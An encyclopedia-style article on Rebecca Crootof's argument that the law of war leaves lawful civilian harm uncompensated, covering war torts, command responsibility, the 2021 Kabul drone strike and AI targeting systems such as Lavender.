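# Rebecca Crootof's "AI and the Actual IHL Accountability Gap"

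## The law on civilian harm, and the debate over autonomous weapons before 2022

"AI and the Actual IHL Accountability Gap" is a short 2022 essay by the law professor Rebecca Crootof, published in a series on automated warfare by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Crootof argues that military AI makes it harder to hold anyone liable for unlawful harm in war, but that the larger accountability gap predates AI, because the law of war attaches almost no liability to civilian harm that is accidental or otherwise lawful.

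### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war fight, regardless of who started it. Many of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017), lists three basic rules: distinction, proportionality and precautions. All three are also customary law, so they bind states that never joined the Protocol, including the United States.

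Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality applies once the target is legitimate. Article 51 of the Protocol forbids an attack if the expected civilian loss would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack is therefore judged by what the attackers expected beforehand rather than by how many people died. Article 57 on precautions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that limit civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

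The law does not prohibit all harm to civilians, which can be intended, incidental or accidental. Soldiers who shoot villagers they know to be civilians intend the harm, which breaches distinction and is a war crime. Incidental harm, often called collateral damage, is expected but not intended, as when a pilot bombs an ammunition depot knowing that the blast will probably kill the family next door. It is lawful unless the expected deaths are excessive. Accidental harm is neither intended nor expected, as when a missile's guidance fails and it lands on a block of flats. Attackers who took all feasible precautions have usually broken no rule in such a case, though lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake can still put a state in breach.

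### Prosecuting people, billing states

When someone breaks the rules, international law offers two routes to accountability. Individuals can be prosecuted for war crimes, and states can be held responsible. The UN's group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons accepted these routes as the relevant framework, although, according to the ICRC's *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems to ensure accountability* (2023), it discussed their application only superficially.

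A war crime is a serious violation of IHL for which an individual can stand trial, and the prosecutor must prove the accused's state of mind as well as the act. As Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts*, the accused must have acted "wilfully", which tribunals have generally read as intentionally or recklessly. A reckless person accepts that a result may happen without being certain that it will. Ordinary negligence, where someone fails to think or check, is not enough. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, has stricter wording. Unless another rule applies, it requires intent and knowledge, and a person intends a consequence only if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Recklessness therefore seems not to meet this standard.

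Victims get little money this way. The court must convict someone before it can order them to make reparations, and its earliest reparations rulings, in 2012 and 2015, provided only for collective remedies.

Under the law of state responsibility, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, and it must then make full reparation. Attribution is seldom difficult in war, because Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes each party responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do. Under the same article, a party that violates the Geneva Conventions or the Protocol "shall, if the case demands, be liable to pay compensation". The 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare contains nearly the same sentence. A claimant need not prove a guilty mind unless the particular rule requires one, but must still prove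 a breach. Article 91 therefore provides no compensation to a family living beside an ammunition depot if the attack on the depot was proportionate.

A state that breaches the law has traditionally paid compensation to another state. Crootof notes that states may now have obligations to individuals too, but individuals have few places to enforce them. The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides consent. When Crootof wrote in 2016, only 72 of the 193 UN members accepted its jurisdiction as compulsory, and China, France, Russia and the United States were not among them.

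In theory the two routes complement each other, but Crootof argues that the criminal route has nearly displaced the other since the Nuremberg trials. She points out that states set up tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda and then a permanent criminal court, but nothing comparable to try themselves.

### Killer robots and the missing defendant

An accountability gap exists when serious harm occurs and no person or state is legally answerable for it. Such a gap can arise without a machine, but the idea came to be applied to machines through the debate over autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody should develop or use such a weapon, since nobody could fairly take the blame for what it did. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, started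 work in London in April 2013. That month Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, suggested that the rules on commanders' liability might need amending.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic set out the most thorough legal version of the worry in *Mind the Gap* (2015). The report covers "fully autonomous" weapons, those without meaningful human control, which Human Rights Watch believed did not yet exist. It considers the possible defendants in turn and rules each one out.

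A robot could perform the physical part of a war crime, such as firing on a soldier who is surrendering, but it could not be held criminally responsible, because it has no intentions, international courts try only human beings, and punishment would mean nothing to it. The programmer and the manufacturer may not have foreseen what it would do. According to Human Rights Watch, the person who deployed it would be directly liable only if they intended to commit a crime by doing so. The usual standard also covers recklessness, so this account makes the accountability gap look somewhat wider than it is.

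The remaining candidate for liability is the commander. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime if they had effective control over the subordinate and knew or had reason to know of the crime. Human Rights Watch sees problems with applying each part of this doctrine to robots. A robot cannot commit a crime in the full sense, so there is no underlying offence. A commander has "reason to know" only after receiving some alarming information, and it is unclear whether one robot's mistake would put anyone on notice about other robots of the same model, or about other kinds of mistakes. Nobody can punish a machine or, perhaps, act fast enough to stop it. A human soldier can be tried for a first, unforeseen atrocity, but no one can be held responsible for what a robot does before its commander is on notice.

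Suing for damages is no more likely to succeed, even in the United States, which is unusually friendly to plaintiffs. The US government is immune from claims over policy choices, combat activities and events in foreign countries, and its contractors share much of that protection. Even without this immunity, a plaintiff would have to show that the weapon was defective. A civilian's death does not prove this, because IHL permits some incidental killing and the weapon may have worked as designed. Human Rights Watch treats this as a problem of evidence, but it is also part of the larger problem that Crootof took up in 2022.

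Human Rights Watch considers one remedy short of a ban, a no-fault scheme in which victims would have to prove only their injury. It rejects the scheme because it thinks that few governments would agree to it and that compensation without blame would neither deter nor condemn. It calls for a ban instead, but concedes in passing that responsibility could be assigned "relatively easily" to the state that used the weapon. *Mind the Gap* therefore shows a lack of *personal* accountability. Whether that leaves an overall accountability gap depends on how much state responsibility is worth.

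### Crootof's "war torts" of 2016

Crootof's article of the following year accepts most of the diagnosis but argues for the opposite remedy. She defines autonomous weapons by their capability to select and engage targets independently, based on information they gather and constraints that people program in advance. By that definition, several armed forces already had them. One example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for enemy radars. Whoever launches it knows what kind of radar it will attack but not which one.

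Crootof argues that autonomous weapons will sooner or later do something terrible that nobody chose. Their software is too complex for anyone to predict in full, especially on a battlefield that no tester has seen and that an enemy is trying to disrupt. She borrows "normal accident" theory, which holds that accidents are inevitable, over a long enough period, in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. She illustrates this with a robotic torpedo boat that sinks a cruise ship and a ground robot that kills everyone in a village. Both acts would be war crimes if people had committed them deliberately.

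Someone who programs an autonomous weapon to massacre civilians is a war criminal, and so is someone who recklessly uses one in a city when it cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. In Crootof's "hard case", the weapon does something that counts as a serious violation of IHL, but nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Under existing law, no individual is criminally liable in that case, and Crootof says none should be.

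The popular proposal for closing the accountability gap was to extend command responsibility to machines. Crootof replies that this would amount to a new crime of negligence. A robot cannot commit the subordinate's crime on which command responsibility normally depends, so commanders would be liable for failing to take reasonable measures when they should have known that the weapon was prone to violations. She objects that negligence involves weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent, whereas criminal law forbids things outright. Lethal accidents are so common in war that a negligence standard would make every commander a war criminal and the label meaningless. The standard would also be hard to confine to robots, since a careless artillery strike can kill just as many people. Finally, she argues that it would be unjust to brand people as criminals for something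 they could not foresee.

The claim about every commander is overstated. By Crootof's own account, American military law already punishes culpably negligent killing, Azerbaijan and the Netherlands recognise war crimes committed through negligence, and tribunals apply a standard close to gross negligence to commanders who ignore their subordinates' crimes. The objection from injustice is stronger, but it applies only where the harm was unforeseeable, so it does not protect a commander who skips the testing. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, are among the lawyers who still support the idea. They want judges to adapt command responsibility by recognising "digital subordinates", and they prefer this to strict liability.

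Crootof instead proposed making states strictly liable for what she called "war torts", so that they would have to pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were at fault. A tort is a civil wrong, which leads to damages rather than prison. In 2016 she defined a war tort as a serious violation of IHL that gives rise to state responsibility, and her 2022 version also includes lawful acts. The same event could be both a war crime and a war tort. Her historical example is Henry Wirz, the Confederate captain whom the Union hanged after the American Civil War over the conditions in his prison camp. Wirz protested that he had no control over the rations or the overcrowding. If that was true, Crootof writes, the Confederacy should have paid, and calling Wirz a war criminal was unjust. If he also enjoyed tormenting prisoners, he deserved a trial as well.

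The argument for strict liability borrows from domestic law on dangerous products and activities. Proving which designer, programmer or officer was careless would be nearly impossible, so under a negligence rule the victims would usually bear the loss. Careful users would also escape liability under that rule, however often they used the weapon. If the state pays every time, it has a reason to consider how often it uses such weapons as well as how carefully. States are also the ones that buy the weapons and can afford the damages. Crootof would allow them one defence, that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

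Crootof's main evidence that states might agree to a law of war torts is Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes*, using the then new Aegis combat system, shot down the airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis had labelled the plane an F-14 fighter, and the crew authorised the shot despite data suggesting that it was no threat. The victims' heirs sued in American courts and lost because the combat immunity applied. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice, where Washington contested the court's jurisdiction and then, in 1996, settled for $61.8 million without admitting fault. Crootof infers that states object more to accepting blame than to paying compensation, and would welcome a legal category that let them pay without admitting to a crime. The inference is plausible, but the case also fits a less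 hopeful reading, in which states pay when they choose to and resist any court that could compel them. She recognises the difficulty and suggests a specialised tribunal, with independent "International Representative Plaintiffs" to bring claims on behalf of victims. Her other argument is that the public will demand a culprit after the first massacre by a robot, and that without a law of war torts, criminal law will expand to meet that demand.

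The 2016 proposal defined war torts as requiring a violation of IHL, but the reasons for strict liability apply to dangerous activities, including lawful ones. This tension mattered later. If a state tests its weapon properly, takes every feasible precaution, and the weapon still kills a busload of civilians, it is not obvious that anyone has violated IHL, and without a violation the proposal does not apply. Crootof mostly assumes that the hard case is a violation. On the article's last pages, she asks why states should not pay for all unanticipated harm to civilians, whatever the weapon, and leaves the question for future work.

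### "There is no gap"

Many military lawyers thought the debate rested on a mistake. James Kraska of the US Naval War College states their position most bluntly in *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021). He holds that the commander is always directly and individually accountable for every means and method of warfare, including AI weapons. Accountability in his sense covers choosing weapons and tactics and overseeing their use. Commanders answer to their military and civilian superiors, who can impose political, institutional and legal sanctions, up to prosecution under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the American military's criminal code. A commander who fields a poorly understood weapon and kills civilians with it can lose the command, or a career, without proof of intent.

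Kraska's argument is a substantive reply to Human Rights Watch, which considered only courts. Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, had already called administrative accountability an overlooked part of the subject. But Kraska uses "accountability" more broadly than his opponents do. A commander who must answer to an admiral is not thereby guilty of a war crime, and the argument does not resolve Crootof's hard case. A commander may also have a duty to answer without being made to do so. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, a CIGI brief, notes that no military organisation is perfectly accountable, just as no computer system is perfectly secure. The *Vincennes* had a commander and a chain of command above him, but according to Crootof the Navy never publicly punished anyone for shooting down Flight 655.

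## What the 2022 essay argues

By 2022 the two sides were arguing mainly over who should be held accountable when a machine breaks the law of war. Crootof's essay of that year takes up civilian harm that breaks no law. It appeared in a CIGI series that grew out of webinars at the University of Waterloo in Canada, according to the university's page on its *AI, Ethics, and Warfare Series*. In *The Ethics of Automated Warfare and Artificial Intelligence*, the editors Momani, Shull and Bélanger introduce it alongside essays on deterrence, drones and tampering with civilian data. The essay closest to it in subject, by Branka Marijan, calls for rules that require a certain level of human control over weapons. If Crootof is right, such rules would leave much of the problem unsolved, because people in full control of their weapons also kill civilians lawfully.

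### The argument in five steps

1. New military technologies put geographic, temporal and agency distance between a person's decision and its effects.
2. This distance makes it harder to hold a person or a state accountable for unlawful harm.
3. Much civilian harm is unintended but lawful, and nobody is liable for lawful harm even when everyone knows who caused it.
4. That gap is older than AI. AI makes it easier to see and may also widen it.
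5. Civilians therefore need new accountability mechanisms.

Most of this follows the summary by Momani and colleagues, who describe a "relative lack" of accountability for acts that can be catastrophic but "technically within the confines of international law". Crootof writes more bluntly, in the abstract of a longer article on war torts (*New York University Law Review*, October 2022), that "no entity is liable for lawful but unintended harmful acts". The suggestion that AI may widen the gap comes from her 2024 blog post.

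The essay describes two accountability gaps. The first concerns unlawful harm, where someone has broken the law but it is hard to establish who is liable. The second concerns lawful harm, where nobody has broken the law, so no one is liable however good the evidence. The word "actual" in the title refers to the second gap, and the conclusion depends only on that one. A reader who thinks courts will have no trouble establishing who is liable for unlawful harm could still agree that civilians need a new remedy.

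### Three kinds of distance

Geographic distance is the most familiar kind. A crew at an air base in Nevada can fire a missile from a drone over Afghanistan, knowing the target only from a video feed. Temporal distance separates a decision from its effect in time, as when a soldier lays a mine and a farmer steps on it twenty years later. With AI, the decision that matters may be an engineer's choice of training data, made years before the war in which the software fails.

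Agency distance arises when something other than a person makes the last choice. In an example from Crootof's 2016 article, a commander decides where a robotic torpedo boat will patrol, and the boat's software picks the target ship. A long chain of command does not create agency distance in this way. The ICRC's *Distance, weapons technology and humanity in armed conflict* (2017) uses the American nuclear deterrent to separate causal distance from temporal distance, since its chain of command is complex but can act within minutes. The links in that chain are people, whom a court could in principle question and try, whereas an autonomous weapon makes at least one link software.

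Each kind of distance can weaken a case about unlawful harm. Remote attackers can more plausibly say that they did not know who was in the house they hit. The facts may change during a long delay, but the law judges attackers on what they expected when they decided. If software chose the target, there may be no guilty mind. Crootof warned in 2016 against assuming that investigators could settle responsibility by "looking at the code", because teams write programs of millions of lines and no member knows the whole.

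These difficulties are greater for prosecutors, who must prove a particular person's state of mind, than for anyone making a claim against a state. In a claim against a state, distance mainly makes a breach harder to prove.

### The Kabul strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The target was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. According to Drop Site News, the military followed him by drone for several hours after seeing him fill some containers. He was taking drinking water home, which was in the same direction as the airport. The operator fired when he arrived home. CIVIC (2021), an advocacy group for civilians in conflict, lists three of Ahmadi's children among the dead, along with a three-year-old, Malika, and a two-year-old, Hayat.

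Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and attributed it to "execution errors" combined with confirmation bias and poor communication, as Kaufman and Liebermann reported in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*. The review also found evidence, missed at the time, that children were at the site two minutes before the launch.

Said found no violation of the law of war and no individual conduct that amounted even to criminal negligence, and blamed an "aggregate process breakdown", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). Negligence is normally easier to prove than the recklessness that a war crime generally requires, so if Said was right, a war crimes prosecutor had no case. That December the Pentagon announced that it would not discipline anyone, according to OPB's *No troops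 disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians* (2021). The generals in charge had recommended improvements to strike operations but no punishments, and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, approved their recommendations. Kraska's kind of accountability, in which commanders answer to their superiors, was available here but led to no sanction.

State responsibility looks more promising, because American forces fired the missile and the Pentagon admitted the mistake. But the United States would owe reparations only if it had breached a rule, and killing civilians by mistake does not in itself violate IHL if the attackers followed all the rules. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, quoted in Talbert and Wolfendale's *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, infers this from the structure of the rules.

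The family's best argument would be that the military did not do everything feasible to verify its target. The confirmation bias and the missed evidence of children make this a serious argument. Said called the decision "understandable" given what the military knew that day and how much danger it believed its forces were in, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). But Said's full report is secret, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The harm in Kabul may therefore have been unlawful, though nobody has established that.

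If the strike was lawful, the United States had no legal duty to pay the survivors. Harm from lawful conduct may create a moral claim to reparations but not a legal one, according to Verdict's legal analysis of the strike, *A Tragic Mistake* (2021). The survivors had only the promise of a condolence payment, which a military makes voluntarily and without admitting liability. The Intercept reported in *The U.S. Still Owes Money to Family of 10 Afghans It Killed* that some of them later moved to California and were struggling there while they waited for the money.

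### The same strike with an AI error

Suppose software, rather than a person, had mistaken Ahmadi for a militant. An AI decision-support system might have flagged the car for an officer, who then approved the strike, or an autonomous weapon might have selected the car and fired.

The officer who approves a machine's recommendation is in much the same legal position as the people who made the real decision. A prosecutor would still have to show that the officer knew the people in the car and the house were civilians, or consciously took the risk that they were. Relying on the software gives the officer one more explanation for the mistake.

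With the autonomous weapon, nobody forms a belief about Ahmadi, so the prosecutor has to look at earlier decisions. Crootof wrote in 2016 that if such a weapon is legally like any other, the person who deploys it is liable only if they intended civilian harm, or foresaw that it was reasonably likely and went ahead. A 2022 report from SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, includes developers among the possible defendants if they intend an attack on protected people or know that the weapon will cause excessive civilian harm. The important evidence would then be what commanders and engineers knew about the software's error rate, which could make a conviction easier. If tests had shown that the software often mistook water containers for bombs, and a commander had read the results and used it anyway, the prosecutor would have documentary evidence of recklessness. If the tests had shown nothing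 wrong, no one would be criminally liable, as in 2021.

The state's position changes less. SIPRI points out that a state could, in theory, be responsible for a breach its agents commit in developing or using an autonomous weapon. The family would still have to prove a breach, but they would now have to do so by showing that a secret system was tested less thoroughly than was feasible. If there was no breach, they would still depend on a voluntary payment.

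Replacing the human error with a machine error therefore moves the search for a culpable person to an earlier stage and makes the evidence more technical, but it does not give the family a claim for lawful harm. The two versions also differ less than they seem to. Bo (2025), in *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that errors by autonomous weapons are likely to come from a chain of human and machine errors, so accountability should cover the whole system of people and technology.

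Said's account of the real strike describes something similar among people alone. Talbert and Wolfendale note that many people carry out a drone strike together, each with only part of the relevant knowledge, so an inquiry into what each person knew may find nobody to blame. But in their view, someone who cares too little about civilians to notice a danger to them deserves blame for that failure, even though the harm was unintended. A large military organisation can thus create something close to agency distance without any AI. This supports Crootof's claim that the problem is old, though it also suggests that AI adds less to the difficulty of finding a culprit than the talk of distance implies.

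### Law, prediction and moral judgement

The essay's description of the law is the best-supported part of its argument. In *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, Hathaway and Squires (2026) agree that states must compensate civilians for unlawful harm but not for lawful harm. They add that victims of unlawful acts often receive nothing either.

Accidental harm in war also predates AI. In *"Mistakes" in War*, Hathaway and Khan (2024) discuss the Kabul strike alongside the American bombing of a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed 42 staff and patients, and a 2019 operation against the Islamic State in which American forces killed dozens of women and children. Officials described the hospital bombing as a mistake and any civilian deaths in the 2019 operation as accidental. Whether each attack was lawful is a separate question.

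The claim that distance will make liability harder to assign is partly a prediction about how investigators and courts will handle new evidence. The claim that AI will widen the accountability gap for lawful harm is also a prediction, and a less certain one. Crootof conceded in 2016 that autonomous weapons might prove more "humane" than human soldiers. If they did, fewer civilians would die by accident, but the families of those killed would find it no easier to claim compensation.

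The call for new mechanisms rests on a moral judgement, because the absence of a legal claim does not alone show that there ought to be one. Crootof's 2024 post, *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI*, argues that soldiers presumably understand and accept the risk of deadly accidents, whereas civilians do not. This is doubtful for conscripts, but that is a reason to do more for them rather than less for civilians. A defender of the present law might reply that states deliberately struck a balance between military needs and humanity, and that lawful deaths are part of it, but that balance concerns which attacks are permissible and does not settle who should bear the losses they cause.

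### From the weapon to the law

The 2022 essay locates the accountability gap in the law of war itself, but in 2016 Crootof attributed it to the unpredictability of autonomous weapons, which she called "fundamentally different" from earlier ones. Her examples included Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Many people called for prosecutions for war crimes or murder. Crootof asked whether anyone would have been accountable if an autonomous weapon had fired the missile. On her 2016 account, this gap would not exist without autonomous weapons, although she thought a successful ban unlikely.

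By October 2022, Crootof was writing that the law of armed conflict has a "built-in accountability gap", in an abstract that mentions neither AI nor autonomous weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons would not close a gap built into the law itself. Her wider definition of a war tort follows from this view of the gap.

The broader idea was already in a footnote to the 2016 article, where Crootof cites the international lawyer Michael Reisman. Nearly twenty years earlier, he had proposed that states should compensate civilians for unintended injuries whether or not anyone had violated the law of war. His proposal is further evidence that the gap was visible before the debate over military AI.

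### The 2024 restatement

Crootof published her 2024 post on Opinio Juris, an international law blog. By then she was the first visiting scholar on ethical, legal and societal implications at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, but she wrote the post in a personal capacity.

The post states explicitly that the gap includes incidental as well as accidental harm. The word "unintended" had left some doubt, since attackers may not want incidental deaths but do expect them. Including these deaths makes the claim much broader, because the law deliberately permits proportionate incidental harm, which would continue even if no weapon ever malfunctioned. Crootof wants a mechanism that compensates "all harmed civilians".

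She also pairs this "back-end" legal accountability with "front-end" moral accountability, in which the people who fund and design a technology consider early on how it might fail, who might misuse it and whom it would affect. Nobody at DARPA is legally liable for design choices, and she thinks nobody should be, but she wants the people there to feel responsible for those choices.

Crootof's most useful example is a DARPA programme called Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy. An ethics working group recommended making the system easier to explain and its interface more intuitive and less biasing. The designers welcomed this as good engineering. The changes gave operators more information and options, and let them use the system in ways that reduced the risk of certain accidents. Confirmation bias played a part in Kabul, so a less biasing interface could matter a good deal.

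Another DARPA programme, ASIMOV, aims to develop benchmarks for the ethical performance of autonomous systems in military scenarios. Crootof hopes the benchmarks will help designers, allies and regulators. They might also help prosecutors, since a commander who used a weapon despite its poor score would find it hard to plead ignorance.

These examples come from the agency where Crootof was working, and she gives no figures on whether such design work reduces civilian deaths. She does not offer it as a substitute for compensation. She expects accidents to continue however careful designers are, and a more accurate bomb does not save civilians whose deaths the attackers have already judged proportionate.

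## Is the gap real, and does AI change it?

Crootof claims that the law leaves lawful harm without a remedy and that military AI makes this problem worse. Lawyers who study state responsibility largely accept the first claim and doubt the second.

### What states already answer for

The killer-robot debate was mostly about whom to prosecute, and few lawyers asked how state responsibility would work when software helped to choose a target. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin finds one real difficulty. A state acts only through people, so a claimant must trace the breach to something a person did or failed to do. An officer who nominally supervises a system too fast to check may not have caused the breach. Boutin argues that in that case the commanders or officials who chose the system, set its limits and sent it into battle did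 cause it. Because their conduct also counts as the state's, she concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states.

Claims could also be based on what a state did before a weapon was used. Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of new weapons, and the Geneva Conventions oblige them to ensure respect for the law. Boutin infers a duty to test whatever contractors supply, and argues that a state that never asked how a system worked cannot plead ignorance. Inadequate testing might therefore itself be the breach in Crootof's "hard case" of 2016, in which a weapon does something terrible that nobody chose.

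None of this helps if there was no breach, and Boutin accepts that strict liability for military AI would need new rules. Her analysis is therefore a better answer to Human Rights Watch than to Crootof, whom she lists among those who already thought attribution was straightforward.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, tests the point with a hypothetical case. A state guards its base with a system that detects people who carry weapons and ignore warnings. One night, villagers carrying machetes for protection flee an attack and come towards the base. In one version, the system flags them, human sentries agree that they look hostile, and the commander orders the guns to fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires without human approval.

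Pacholska thinks the first version breaks no rule if the commander could not feasibly have checked further. She thinks the second version does break a rule, because nobody verified the target, and that the state is responsible through the commander who fielded the weapon. The villagers' families would thus have a claim if the machine acted alone but not if people made the same mistake, which is nearly the reverse of what campaigners against killer robots feared. She argues that IHL creates the gap in the first version, and that it makes no legal difference whether the bad information came from software or from sentries.

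Her verdict on the autonomous weapon is the weaker of the two because it assumes that a human check would have helped, but in the first version the sentries looked and still got it wrong.

### Honest mistakes

Pacholska's first verdict depends on whether an attacker who honestly and reasonably mistakes civilians for fighters breaches the principle of distinction, a question lawyers have not settled.

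Some scholars argue that an attack on civilians can violate the rule of distinction even if it results from a reasonable mistake. The treaty articles on distinction forbid attacks on civilians without mentioning state of mind, whereas the corresponding war crime requires wilfulness. These scholars reason that the drafters could have written intent into the basic rule if they wanted it to matter. Others reply that "directing" an attack at civilians already implies some intent, and that an attacker who makes a reasonable mistake lacks it.

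Pacholska cautiously prefers the second view. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of the few bodies empowered to rule on a state's liability for breaches of IHL, accepted in 2005 that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property. It found no evidence that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the High Court in London, ruling on arms exports to Saudi Arabia, described distinction as a ban on intentional attacks. Israel, New Zealand and the United States also treat intent as part of the rule. Pacholska admits that this support is thin, and the High Court's remark may not have been necessary to its decision. Condolence payments don't show which view is right, because states also make them after obvious violations.

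If the stricter reading prevailed, every strike on a misidentified civilian would be a breach, however careful the attackers had been, and the state would owe reparations. The gap Crootof describes would shrink to incidental harm and pure malfunctions, and lawyers usually excuse such malfunctions as events beyond the state's control.

The gap also shrinks, on either reading, if most accidents turn out to be careless. Pacholska observes that attackers who hit the wrong target have often failed to verify it, and that lawyers commonly treat such cases as breaches of both precautions and distinction. Her example is the American military's own report on the hospital bombing in Kunduz. Hathaway and Khan are suspicious of the word "mistake". In their account, the officer who prepares a strike can blame the commander for demanding an unrealistic casualty estimate, and the commander can blame the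 intelligence, so everyone involved feels innocent when civilians die. An inquiry into the whole process might find a breach in what each participant sees as bad luck.

Crootof could reply that even if every "accident" proves to be negligent, the law still imposes no liability for proportionate incidental harm. She could also reply that victims may be unable to prove a breach even when there was one, because the attacking state usually holds the target file and the test results. The first reply serves her argument better, because the second concerns the enforcement of existing rules, a problem that stronger courts could in principle fix without any new liability for lawful harm.

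### Machine error and human error

Kevin Jon Heller's 2023 article "The Concept of 'the Human' in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons" also starts from the existing accountability gap and uses it to defend autonomous weapons. A normally reliable cruise missile will eventually malfunction and kill civilians, and a soldier will eventually fire on a vehicle he sincerely believes is an enemy tank. The soldier is not a criminal in either case. When an autonomous weapon misidentifies a target, there is likewise no criminal to blame, so Heller thinks this is a concern only if such weapons make the gap larger than it already is with human soldiers. He expects the gap to shrink because machines lack the biases and emotions that impair human judgement.

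Heller and Crootof agree that human warfare already produces deaths for which nobody is liable. Heller uses this point to answer critics of autonomous weapons, while Crootof sees a defect in the law that needs a remedy whether or not states adopt such weapons.

In *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a reply to Heller, Marta Bo quotes Crootof's description of the gap as built into the law but does not accept that it is inevitable. She attributes it to a criminal law aimed at intended harm and to governments with little will to address other harm. She also doubts that anyone can make Heller's comparison between humans and autonomous weapons, because statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, a system's measured accuracy depends on the sample its testers used, and people and software increasingly choose targets together. Bo cites a report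 by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI decision-support system that Israel used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. If he approved the wrong person, it would be hard to classify the error as either human or mechanical.

The gap should be measured by the total number of mistakes, not the error rate, because that total is what civilians are exposed to. It also depends on how many attacks there are. Scharf and Bazzy cite reports that Lavender initially flagged as many as 37,000 men and was wrong up to a tenth of the time, which would mean as many as 3,700 mistakes. Analysts who erred twice as often would have made that many mistakes only after naming 18,500 people. Another Israeli system, Gospel, reportedly raised the production of targets from tens a year to hundreds a day. These figures do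 not measure deaths, because not everyone the software flags is attacked, but they show how AI could widen Crootof's gap even if it is more accurate than the people it assists.

Bo disagrees with Crootof about the remedy. Bo wants courts to rethink criminal responsibility and give more attention to failures of supervision and to risks that commanders and developers could have foreseen. She also warns against simply blaming the nearest human, as happened in aviation, where pilots remained responsible while automation took over more of the flying. These changes might help courts hold more culpable people responsible, but they could not provide accountability for a death that involved no crime.

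### Stretching command responsibility

Scharf and Bazzy go further than Bo and name the doctrines they would change. Commanders already have duties to train subordinates, prevent their crimes and discipline offenders. For a "digital subordinate", training would mean designing the software to respect IHL, testing it and correcting its errors. Commanders would be liable if they should have known that the software would cause violations, and developers, procurement officers and operators could count as commanders. Scharf and Bazzy also propose a doctrine of "digital co-perpetrators", which would cover people who knowingly relied on AI in ways that made unlawful outcomes more likely.

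Treating a procurement officer as a commander strains a doctrine that requires a commander to have effective control over whoever commits the crime. One of their main examples also fits the proposal badly. In late 2023 Israel used an experimental AI tool to locate Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, from his phone calls. Officers approved a strike despite warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and the strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. The tool had found the right man, so the remaining question is whether the officers accepted excessive civilian deaths. A court can decide that under the ordinary rule of proportionality, without treating the tool as a subordinate. If the deaths were not excessive, the attack was lawful, and neither of the new doctrines would help the families.

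In her 2024 post, Crootof rejects expanding command responsibility as misguided and insufficient. She thinks it misguided for the reason she gave in 2016, that it would turn negligence into a war crime. Her second objection is harder for Scharf and Bazzy to answer, because criminal liability, however broad, requires a crime, and most of the harm that concerns Crootof involves none.

### The school in Minab

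Scharf and Bazzy open their article with an imaginary strike on a building that AI has flagged as a weapons store but that is sheltering displaced families. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guard compound. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to Frankel's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026).

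There is no final count of the dead. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, according to the Associated Press report *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. A UN fact-finding mission put the toll at 156 or more, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026). Turse (2026) gave a toll of at least 175 in *Pentagon Report*.

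The Pentagon has not released its review, so its findings are known only through officials who spoke to reporters. Bloomberg published an investigation in September 2026. Erfan's (2026) newsletter summary, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports that Bloomberg's sources blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, though its headline names only AI as a cause.

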